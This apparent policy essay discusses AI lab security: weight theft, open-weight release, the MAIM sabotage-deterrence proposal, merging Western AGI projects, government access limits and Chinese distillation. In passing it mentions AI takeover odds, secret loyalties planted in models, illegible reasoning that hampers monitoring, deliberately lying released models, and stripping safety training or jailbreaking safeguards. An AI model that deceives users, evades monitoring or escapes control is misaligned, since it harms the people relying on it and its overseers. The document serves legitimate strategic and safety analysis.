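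Companies also put money into models that they then give away. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes how the American startup Thinking Machines tested Inkling, a powerful model, for dangerous abilities and then released its weights. The news site Transformer, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the performance of the best open-weight models only about 15% below that of closed ones. A developer can still see some reason to build a model that it expects everyone to have. Jordan found this mysterious too, but a company can gain customers, staff and influence from a model that others also have.

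This is good evidence against the claim that easy theft stops the race, but weaker evidence against the claim that it slows the race, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent with perfect security. Some investors may also have underestimated the risk, or hoped that security would improve in time.

The same record makes Jordan's worry less serious, at least for companies. If weak security against foreign spies did little to hold investment back, strong security probably won't do much to speed it up. But keeping a valuable method secret from domestic competitors makes the original discovery worth much more, because a rival that learns the method from a departing engineer can use it to win the same customers.

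### Would states behave differently?

The argument that vulnerability restrains racing should apply better to states than to companies. A government doesn't care much about subscriptions, and if it wants a military advantage over one particular rival, theft by that rival removes that advantage. A leader whose main rival copies every model also gives up little by slowing down, as Greenblatt and Larsen argue in their roadmap for Plan C.

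The early nuclear arms race suggests that theft doesn't restrain racing. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, with the help of stolen American designs. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, though he could have concluded that any new weapon would soon leak too. This is only one case, and the Soviets might have built a hydrogen bomb whatever he did. Still, the American government responded to losing its advantage by looking for a new one, much as it does in Greenblatt's bad order of events.

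Theft is also an unreliable source of reassurance. A government that has stolen one model can't be sure of stealing the next, which may be the one that matters. The victim may not know what was taken, so theft calms only the thief unless both sides are stealing successfully. Neither government can easily mention its thefts in negotiations, because that would tell the other side what to fix. A government that discovers a theft is likely to become more afraid.

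Another commenter in the LessWrong thread thought governments would find the bargain absurd. An AI close to AGI could help build better military drones, more productive factories and biological weapons. No government that had one would let rivals steal it just so they could better estimate how far behind they were.

Even so, a state that expects to be able to copy the winner's model has less reason to panic about losing. That could matter in a crisis, when a government that expected to be shut out for good might attack a rival's data centers. But access by agreement would serve this purpose as well as theft.

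### Could rivals share access instead?

The main benefit Habryka describes comes from information, which rivals could in principle give each other. One participant in the thread suggested that each side let the other send questions to its model and receive answers through an API. Each side could then see what the other had, and the weights would stay secure.

Habryka replied that it would be very hard to know whether the model behind the connection was really the other side's best, and whether someone had weakened it to hide its abilities. If rivals could check both, he thought they would get much of the benefit of theft. They wouldn't get the other benefit, since a leader that shares only its model's answers keeps its advantage. Greenblatt expected that good enough verification was possible with considerable effort, and added that spies might provide it anyway.

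If they do, the best security would prevent theft of the weights without hiding everything else. RAND's separate levels for weights and secrets allow for this. A rival that knew roughly how capable a model was and how many chips were training the next one would have most of the information Habryka cares about, but no copy of the model to build on.

AI companies are still reluctant to show much even to outsiders with no wish to compete. In its 2023 *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying private data and models without copying them, said independent researchers found it virtually impossible to get direct access to leading AI systems. Companies found such access hard to arrange and feared it would weaken their security. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the same conflict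 between security and outside evaluators' access. One participant in the LessWrong thread was hopeful that OpenMined's tools could help show whether a model was a developer's most powerful one, but Habryka suspected it would be hard to build confidence without leaking information.

METR's experience in 2026 suggests how far AI companies are from full transparency. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member describes how METR assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. METR had to justify each question in advance and couldn't ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked before publication. One METR employee spent three weeks testing a company's systems from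 the inside and couldn't discuss it even with his own manager. These companies had agreed to work with METR, a nonprofit, so a Chinese inspector would presumably get much less access.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would give rivals far more. Anyone could buy computing time in the data centers where companies develop AI, and could use it to run experiments on the newest models, as the companies' own researchers do. To protect the weights, the data centers would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and a copy of everything they sent would go into a public record. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days even if the thieves used the whole connection, and they would have to disguise each piece because anyone could inspect the record.

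This would provide both of Habryka's benefits without any theft. Companies could see what their rivals were doing, and a new method would give its inventor almost no lasting advantage. The plan gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read, which might make them more capable but harder to monitor. Each company now has a reason to investigate such models in case its competitors do. If all research were open, each would know whether anyone was investigating them.

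Openness on this scale has drawbacks that nobody raised in the LessWrong thread. Companies might avoid studying how their models misbehave, because they couldn't keep embarrassing results private. Secret projects elsewhere could also use the published methods. The plan's rationale for accepting this risk is that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and that regulation will be better if outside experts can see the evidence.

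## Deterrence by sabotage: the Superintelligence Strategy proposal

A rival that can break into a developer's computers to steal a model can also damage them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, bases a national strategy on this threat of sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that no great power will let a rival use AI to dominate it, and that each will sabotage the other's projects first if necessary. If both sides know this, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

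Superintelligence Strategy argues that this mutual vulnerability largely exists already and that governments should preserve and stabilize it. That conflicts with the view that AI labs should be as secure as possible, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that nobody is able to sabotage.

### From spying to sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of the strategy. They start from the premise that the only state with superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no rival could rely on its promise not to. They add that even allies would have reason to object, since the state might lose control of its AI.

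The process begins with intelligence agencies spying on rivals for signs of a bid for dominance. The clearest sign is what Superintelligence Strategy calls an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without people. A state that sees this coming warns its rival and can demand inspections. If the rival carries on, the state starts with covert sabotage that sets back training, then moves to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers. The last step is to attack targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at any point.

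MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished, rather than on the threat of revenge after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The threat can work even if the victim could never prove who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The claims are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%), that China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%), and that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Their product is about 25%. A commenter on the post got about 60% by counting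 milder sabotage, mostly cyberattacks, but expected such sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

### Can a project be closed to thieves but open to saboteurs?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Yet they advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Their proposal therefore calls for weights that are hard to steal, in a project that other great powers can still sabotage.

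One way to do this is to stop at an intermediate security level, such as SL3 or SL4, which would keep out most criminals but not a powerful state's top-priority attack. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5. Without SL5, rivals could see more of what a project was doing, and their cyberattacks would work well enough to reduce their need for missiles.

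But a state that can get in to sabotage a model may also be able to copy it, and terrorists could then steal the copy if the state guarded it badly. Theft also shortens the leader's lead. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's critique counted that as a kind of sabotage itself, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants the leader to spend that lead on safety.

The other way is to choose defenses that work only against theft. Stealing a model means moving a large file out, while a saboteur needs to get something harmful in or damage the building, and a spy may need only a short message. Brundage's limit of ten gigabytes a day would delay the theft of a model by months, but a one-megabyte summary of the model's test results would use a ten-thousandth of a day's allowance.

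| Defense | Against theft of weights | Against sabotage | Against observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on outgoing data | Strong | Little effect | Little effect |
| Several people must approve any transfer of weights | Helps against insiders | Little effect | Little effect |
| Backups and checks for tampering | None, and each backup needs guarding | Shortens the delay | None |
| Underground or scattered data centers | Little effect | Helps against physical attack | Helps against satellites |
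| Isolation from outside networks | Strong | Helps against remote attack | Helps against remote spying |
| Vetting staff and dividing up secrets | Helps | Helps | Helps |

A developer could therefore protect its weights quite well with the first two defenses and still be open to sabotage and observation. The last two help against all three threats, and they are a large part of what SL5 requires. A developer that adopts SL5 only to stop theft will also make itself much harder to sabotage or watch, and a rival cannot easily tell its motive.

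Remaining vulnerable to sabotage is dangerous because a saboteur might corrupt a model without stopping it. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or claim that it had, making the United States afraid to use the model for military work. That might help deterrence, but a developer that failed to notice the flaws could put a dangerous model into service. Attacks on the power supply or the building would not corrupt the model, but they would be much more likely to start a war.

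### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so the leader could advance in steps too small to seem worth a war. David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a company can come close to fully automating that research without intending to. If full automation then led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would have no time to respond.

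Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put that period at months to years. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold.

But this example also counts against MAIM, because if vague threats deter, they can protect an AI project from sabotage as well as restrain it. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 American nuclear policy as a reason for China not to sabotage an American AI project with a cyberattack.

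### What can a rival see?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits. A large data center is easy to find, but its size doesn't reveal what the model inside can do. Even developers have trouble predicting a new model's abilities, and they can improve it a good deal after its main training.

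Inspections would help, and under MAIM a state is supposed to be able to get them by threatening sabotage. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state knows its rival has crossed the line, and it may need inspections to know that. The state could threaten unrelated targets instead, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on rival projects anyway, and suggest verifying where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centers. Spying would remove the circularity, because a state could gather enough evidence for its first threat without anyone's permission. But that works best while AI companies are easy to spy on, and the circularity would return if security improved before inspections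 began.

### Is a delay enough?

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, one of the most successful acts of cyber sabotage, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises described in the MIRI essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

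A delay can be enough to prevent domination if the rival is close behind. If China is six months behind, a six-month setback to the American project lets China catch up, provided its own work continues undisturbed. China would then have to keep watching and perhaps strike again.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

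An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose that a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state, a failed bid is worth nothing, and an agreement with its rival to slow down together is worth 40. If sabotage stops nine bids in ten, a bid is worth 10 on average, so the state prefers the agreement. If better security cuts that to three in ten, a bid is worth 70 and the state will try. Sabotage deters the state only if it stops at least 60% of bids. But if no agreement is on offer and giving up is also worth nothing, even a one-in-ten chance of success makes a bid worthwhile. Sabotage therefore deters much better when a state that gives up its bid gets something in return, such as a share of the benefits or a matching halt by the rival.

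Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened the riskiest ones most severely, and guarding against attack would divert money and effort from its research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

This last reply assumes that only a state planning to dominate would want strong defenses. A government could also want them to keep out terrorists, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, or to stop a rival from stealing its lead. Rivals that treated every well-defended project as hostile would sometimes attack a careful developer.

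### Would sabotage lead to war?

The attacked state might strike back, or mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Delaney notes that China seems unable to hit American soil with its long-range missiles without the United States fearing that the warheads are nuclear. States could also attack too early because of bad intelligence. A later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), adds that in a crisis even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

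Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real, but blame them on the race. They argue that a state that feared domination might attack whether or not anyone had a theory of deterrence, and that agreed steps would give it something to try before war. They think Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it could no longer hope either to disrupt its rivals' AI projects or to steal their best models. If so, very strong security could provoke an attack.

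The choice depends partly on how much the extra time is worth. Delaney compares a slowdown forced by MAIM with an American race and with a war. Suppose people have a 40% chance of solving alignment if the United States races and a 70% chance if MAIM slows everyone down, and that a future shared with China is worth 80% as much as one led by the United States. If a future after nuclear war is worth nothing and racing carries no risk of one, MAIM is better as long as its risk of nuclear war is below about 29%. If racing carries a 10% risk, the threshold rises to about 36%. These numbers are invented too, and someone who thinks alignment is easy would accept a much lower risk of war from MAIM.

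### What better security does to the case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in any country's interest, even if the country cares only about itself. One reason they give is that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They expect that AI companies will remain unable to keep out a determined state for some time, so a rival could sabotage the leader's project, or steal its model if the rival had the skill to use and improve it.

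They build the argument with a series of payoffs for a state facing one rival. Higher numbers are better.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

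In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the third, racing is no better than restraint if the rival holds back but better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favors racing. The last row is the only one in which a state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Theft and sabotage therefore support the argument but are not enough to establish it.

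Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognize that this support may not last. Well-funded projects could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix their own security flaws, and could greatly improve their monitoring and physical protection. If that made cyberattacks and covert sabotage impractical, a rival could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. For instance, the rival might bomb the wrong data center because the other side had started hiding its work.

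Better security would also weaken one of the reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give for lowering the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The value might not return all the way to 4, because they have other reasons for doubting that the winner would dominate, including the chance that it loses control of its AI. With the payoffs in the last row, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in three. If racing alone were worth 4 again, that chance would have to be above one in two. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but a state needs more trust in its rival to justify holding back when a winner can keep what it wins.

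The effect could be larger, because they raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 partly because of deterrence. If losing the deterrent lowered it to 4, racing would again be at least as good as restraint whatever the rival did. Their case would then depend on agreements that reduce the risks without sabotage. They already prefer cooperation and are undecided about deterrence, so they could accept this change, but the agreement would have to be stronger.

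Deterrence might not last even if security stayed weak. Chips and training methods keep improving, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without huge data centers. The commenter on Delaney's post estimated that if efficiency tripled each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size much more easily than a giant data center.

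### If the authors are right, and if they are wrong

If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that exposure restrains both sides, a country that adopts SL5 alone would make an agreement less likely, because its rival would lose its best view of the project and its most covert ways of stopping it. The most dangerous time might be just before the defenses were ready. The new data centers would take years to build, and a rival that saw them going up would know how long its easier options would last. Even if the rival didn't attack, it might speed up its own project, as the same commenter suggests.

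The country could reduce this danger by letting inspectors in before it locked spies out, or by improving its security in step with its rival. Inspections would need to be backed by penalties for violations, such as sanctions, because observation alone would not give the rival any more power to stop a bid. A strict limit on outgoing data would probably harm deterrence less than full SL5, since it would protect the weights while still letting the rival observe the project.

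If *Superintelligence Strategy* is wrong about deterrence, leaving the leading project exposed does little good. Perhaps China would not risk sabotage, or the United States would recover from it within weeks. The leader would then have exposed its project to theft and tampering and gained no restraint in return, whereas strong security would let it keep a lead it could use for safety work. A well-secured leader would still have less reason to seek an agreement, which is the older objection to link 6 (that rivals' reactions don't cancel the gain).

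Some RAND researchers would seek stability through resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first, which is why missile submarines were stabilizing. But a hardened AI project could protect a country's ability to win, not just its ability to retaliate, as submarines do. Resilience would therefore reassure a rival only if the rival had some other reason to believe that nobody was about to win.

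That reason would probably have to come from verification, meaning ways to check that each side is keeping its promises. Delaney lists verification research among the few steps that make sense both for supporters of MAIM and for people who would rather the United States raced.

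## One Western project or several: security and the number of developers

The United States has several frontier developers, although deterrence by sabotage treats each country as a single player. Security affects how many developers there will be. It keeps out thieves who could not reach the frontier by themselves, and its cost can drive out smaller firms. It also gives governments a reason to merge companies so that they have only one project to guard.

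In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought considered the extreme case of merging all the Western AGI projects, or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one trains new models from scratch. They use "Western" to mean more or less American. Their best guess was that this centralization would do more harm than good because it would give one project too much power, but they were very uncertain.

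### Thieves, costs and mergers

Protecting weights from theft mostly affects racing between countries. American companies probably learn more from each other's departing engineers than from break-ins, so better security changes little among them. Between countries, it lengthens the leader's lead, and Davidson and Hadshar think a country with a longer lead has less need to hurry. They concede that the United States would also have less reason to race if China could steal its weights very easily, as Jordan and Habryka suspected. They still expect better security to reduce racing because American leaders would feel safer, but only if those leaders realize that theft has become harder.

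Security costs can reduce the number of developers that a market supports. Suppose that selling AGI brings in $300 billion a year and a frontier project costs $90 billion. Three competitors splitting the revenue equally would each make $10 billion. If strong security adds $20 billion to each one's costs, all three lose money until one leaves. Regulation can have a similar effect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that a rich frontier lab can absorb such rules more easily than a small open-source team.

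The firms that leave first are probably the ones furthest behind, so their exit may not ease competition among the leaders. A leader two months ahead of its nearest rival is still two months ahead after the fifth-placed company gives up. The rules also help any foreign country whose companies don't have to follow them.

A merger would go further. Aschenbrenner thought only something close to a government project could keep the risk of theft below 10%, and the US government has since moved somewhat closer to controlling AI companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. In June, Fortune (2026) covered proposals for the government to own part of the AI companies and quoted Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warning that "the momentum is on the side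 of people who want to nationalize" them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) credits the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI with bringing the question to public attention.

None of these steps merges developers, so five companies could still race each other even if a government owned shares in all of them or vetted their models.

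### What would a merger do to racing?

A merger would end open competition between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would achieve much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and the government could restrain separate companies by regulating them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible, and it gives them a reason to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

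That last benefit looked weaker by 2025. A commenter noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. One author agreed that this counted against relying on consumers, and said that other conversations had made them more worried about racing. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

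The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would build AGI in 24 months and China would take 30. If pooling the companies' chips saves the Americans six months, their lead doubles to 12 months, and they can go more slowly near the end. But China might pool its own chips in response and save six months too, which returns the lead to six. If bureaucracy then delays the American project by three months, the lead is only three. Both countries would also reach AGI sooner than if neither had pooled its chips, with less time to prepare.

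Davidson and Hadshar also warn that politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause when a pause was most useful. Centralizing could therefore lengthen the lead (link 1) but make the leader less willing to use it to pause (link 4).

Some commenters thought a single project would be slow. One considered this the most important point, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. Another blamed centralized funding for decades of slow progress in nuclear fusion, though a third thought fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. An author replied that bureaucracy makes a project less competent in general, including at reducing the risks of AI. But the author accepted that one project would be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree. Its researchers could also investigate an alarming result without a domestic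 competitor overtaking them.

### Is one project harder to rob?

Merging the Western projects into one would give thieves fewer security systems to attack and perhaps fewer models to steal. The merged project would also have more money for security than any one company, and better access to government protection.

A commenter illustrated the advantage with invented figures. In the example, hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model from one central project. With three separate projects, even if splitting their effort reduces each chance to 33%, they get at least one model about 70% of the time. Three projects would be as safe as one only if each chance was no more than about 21%. The commenter added that companies differ in how much they care about security, so hackers can pick the weakest.

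The calculation treats the three attempts as independent. If all three companies followed the same government rules and bought from the same suppliers, their defenses would tend to hold or fail together, and the number of projects would matter less. A merged project can still have weak links. The F-35, Ladish's example of theft through careless contractors, was a single government program.

A merged project could also be larger than the companies it replaced combined. In one author's example, the government merges three companies of 100 employees each and expands the project to 1,000 people to beat China. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking something vital, the risk of a leak rises from 26% to 63%. A commenter thought it fairer to compare projects with the same total resources, in which case the merged one has less software to check. The right comparison depends on the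 reason for the merger, since a project meant to win a race would probably grow.

The authors' best answer is that security only has to be good enough. One of them guessed that the US government would be able to bring between two and five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5.

### Would China try harder?

Davidson and Hadshar expected a merger to give China a stronger motive to steal, which could cancel the security gain against China. Suppose a merger raises security from SL3 to SL4 on RAND's scale but also turns the project from one Chinese target among many into a top priority. China would then mount an SL5 operation instead of an SL4 one and would probably still get in, but criminals and weaker states would not. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's view that centralizing would do more to protect the weights from other thieves than from China.

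One commenter objected that making theft harder should discourage China, as it would everyone else. An author replied that China is more capable than other thieves, so the added difficulty would discourage it less, and that it already wants the weights more. If a merged American project also reduced China's chance of reaching AGI first on its own, theft would become more attractive to China.

Another commenter found a flaw in the comparison. It was between one project and several at the same date, when the merged project would probably have the more capable AI. But China's reason to steal a model depends on what the model can do. The commenter argued that at any given level of capability, China has the same reason to steal but a merged project has better security, so a merger should reduce theft.

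An author answered that the merger itself would suggest to China that Washington thought AGI was the one thing that mattered and meant to dominate. The commenter found this plausible, but pointed out that the United States might instead merge its companies to make the technology safe, and that China could then react differently. The author thought that much less likely.

A merger would probably do less now than in 2024 to convince China that Washington takes AI seriously, because China has since seen the White House vet new models and American politicians debate nationalization. If China is already trying its hardest to steal frontier models, a merger would protect them better without giving China much more reason to steal them, though outsiders can't easily tell how hard it is trying.

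### Who would control the one project?

Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a lone project would face too few outside checks. Competing companies employ people with the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. They also have to sell good systems to keep up, which gives the public access to those systems. A lone project could keep its best AI to itself, and would work closely with a government led by one president. The project's leaders could more easily give the AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases toward their own interests, because few outsiders would have the expertise to find them. At worst, a small group could use such an AI to seize power permanently.

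The project's founders could build in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could change that policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell to survive. The authors had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

Others have made related arguments for having several developers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build AGI could become the de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. *AI centralization and the one ring* argues that winning people over to your values or earning money by selling them things is fair, but that there is something illegitimate about one project taking that much power, even if many people end up happy with the result. How well a project runs also depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and research priorities, and a commenter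 thought the best of several companies would probably be better managed than a single project.

The importance of all this depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, because if it does, it hardly matters which humans were in charge. Suppose a merger reduced the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but added three percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that the two were equally bad. The merger would be worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover was above 15%. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, while Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk go as high as 75%. Even a high risk of takeover would not automatically justify a merger, since merging could make the race with China worse. One commenter gave up on the idea of a single project because they expected the Trump administration to put someone careless in charge.

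### Does one more developer matter?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argued in a LessWrong post that protecting weights deserves even more attention than it gets. Many safety measures, such as monitoring, depend on how the developer runs the model. A thief can skip these measures and also remove the model's safety training, so it is much harder to build a model that is safe even if stolen than one that is safe when its developer runs it carefully.

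A skeptic replied that none of the likely developers would be careful. If they all scale up as fast as they can, one more adds another chance for something to go wrong but doesn't change the odds drastically. A commenter on the 2024 essay drew a stronger conclusion from the same idea, comparing each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs. Since one dangerous AI could be catastrophic, the commenter argued, the world should have as few projects as possible.

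The disagreement depends partly on how likely each developer is to cause a disaster. If every developer has an independent 10% chance of causing one, five of them together have a 41% chance, and a sixth raises it to 47%. If each has a 50% chance, five make disaster 97% likely, and a sixth adds less than two points. One more developer therefore matters more to someone who thinks each is fairly safe than to someone who expects nearly all of them to fail.

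A thief gets the same model as the victim, including any hidden flaws, so a theft doesn't quite add a separate chance of building a flawed model. The added danger comes from how the thief uses and retrains the model. A country that builds its own AI could make entirely different mistakes.

More developers also means more attempts at making AI safe. One of the essay's authors argued that a single responsible company could help everyone by finding a reliable way to align AI, or by proving that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The author would rather have five projects of which two solve alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter with the urn estimated that a shared solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, and that convincing evidence of danger would have a 30% chance. But they doubted that companies would give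 competitors such valuable knowledge, and thought a few months' head start with a safe AI would give little protection, because attack is easier than defense. To share a solution, a company that closely guards its research methods would have to make an exception for safety methods.

### A deal between two developers or six

Fewer developers should find it easier to agree on a slowdown. If every developer has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, there is a 53% chance that all six members of a group keep theirs, and an 81% chance that both members of a pair do. If one developer broke its promise, others could quickly do the same. The safety policies that AI Lab Watch reviewed for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all left room for the company to weaken its safeguards if other developers did not match them. Since a company can't easily prove how good its security is, each has reason to suspect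 the others of cutting corners.

But security that reduces the number of developers can make cheating more profitable because, as Jordan argued, it lets a winner keep its lead. Suppose a developer that breaks a deal earns $2 billion a month until the others catch up, but only if no other developer has broken it too. If inspectors catch the developer, it earns nothing and pays a $20 billion penalty. The others catch up in two months if theft is easy and in 12 if security is strong.

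| Developers and security | Chance that all keep the deal | Average gain from cheating if nobody notices | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, easy theft | 53% | $2.4 billion | 11% |
| Six, strong security | 53% | $14.2 billion | 41% |
| Two, easy theft | 81% | $3.6 billion | 15% |
| Two, strong security | 81% | $21.6 billion | 52% |

With two developers, a cheater is more likely to be the only one, so the gain from cheating is larger even at the same level of security. Most of the increase comes from the longer lead. The 81% figure also assumes that the larger gain doesn't make either developer more likely to cheat. If it lowered each developer's reliability from 90% to 73%, two well-protected developers would be no more likely to keep a deal than six whose work anyone could steal.

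A government that reduces the number of developers would therefore also need to improve inspections or make winning less valuable. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts better methods as if they were extra chips. At the growth rates RAND reports for methods and computing power, that rule would keep domestic competitors within about ten months of the leader.

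They also describe a compromise in which one project does only the basic training and safety testing, while several private companies adapt and sell its models. This would end the domestic race to train larger models without giving one project control over how everyone uses them. The project would still be a single target for thieves, and the government would have to keep it within that limited role.

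The case for merging projects across borders is in one way stronger, because Washington can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones. An author made this point in the comments, but thought the United States and China were very unlikely to agree to a joint project. Forethought has since explored a US-led coalition modeled on Intelsat, an international organization set up to run communications satellites.

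### From guarding weights to limiting access

Governments can restrict who builds and uses frontier AI without merging developers. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), argues that the reasoning behind weight security will spread to other kinds of access. The easiest target is open release, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. But rivals can also distill a closed model, a paying customer may find a jailbreak (a way around its safeguards), and a thief may get into a poorly guarded data center that runs the model for its developer. Companies can reply only that each attack is unlikely or would take time, and Leicht doesn't expect that to satisfy an intelligence official.

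By that August he had examples. The administration had stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing, its program for selected partners, and told OpenAI to delay its 5.6 models. It accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after long negotiations, and at one point used export controls to take the model off the market. An executive order put the National Security Agency in charge of defining which models concern national security, and set up a nominally voluntary process for the government to see them first.

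Such restrictions would probably hold back followers more than leaders. Small companies would lose the open models they build on and their cheap access to better ones. The few leading companies would still compete with each other. Leicht thinks they will accept a great deal of government control to stay in the race, and that the government needs them in order to keep its strategic advantage. He also expects the arrangement to last, because whoever has the best AI can use it to monitor chips and other developers.

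He calls this outcome inevitable, but his evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. By his own account, officials often partly reverse their restrictions, and Fable 5 did come out. Governments also failed to keep control of strong encryption, though he answers that AI is easier to control because it needs expensive data centers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies have also backed open models in an open letter, while nobody admits to leading the other side.

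Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and wants to spread the power that comes with managing them. He would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers and have Congress pass a law soon, even an imperfect one. He would also strengthen independent evaluators until they tested models better than the NSA does, which would weaken the argument for leaving testing to intelligence agencies. He would tolerate a good deal more misuse and hostile distillation if that let more of the world use the best models.

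## Chinese distillation campaigns: how much of a lead security can hold

A rival can catch up with a leading AI lab without breaking into its systems, by sending questions to the lab's models and training its own models on the answers. American officials say Chinese companies now rely on this method, called distillation, to keep up. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so these campaigns help show how much of a lead lab security can protect.

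### What the American agencies reported

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

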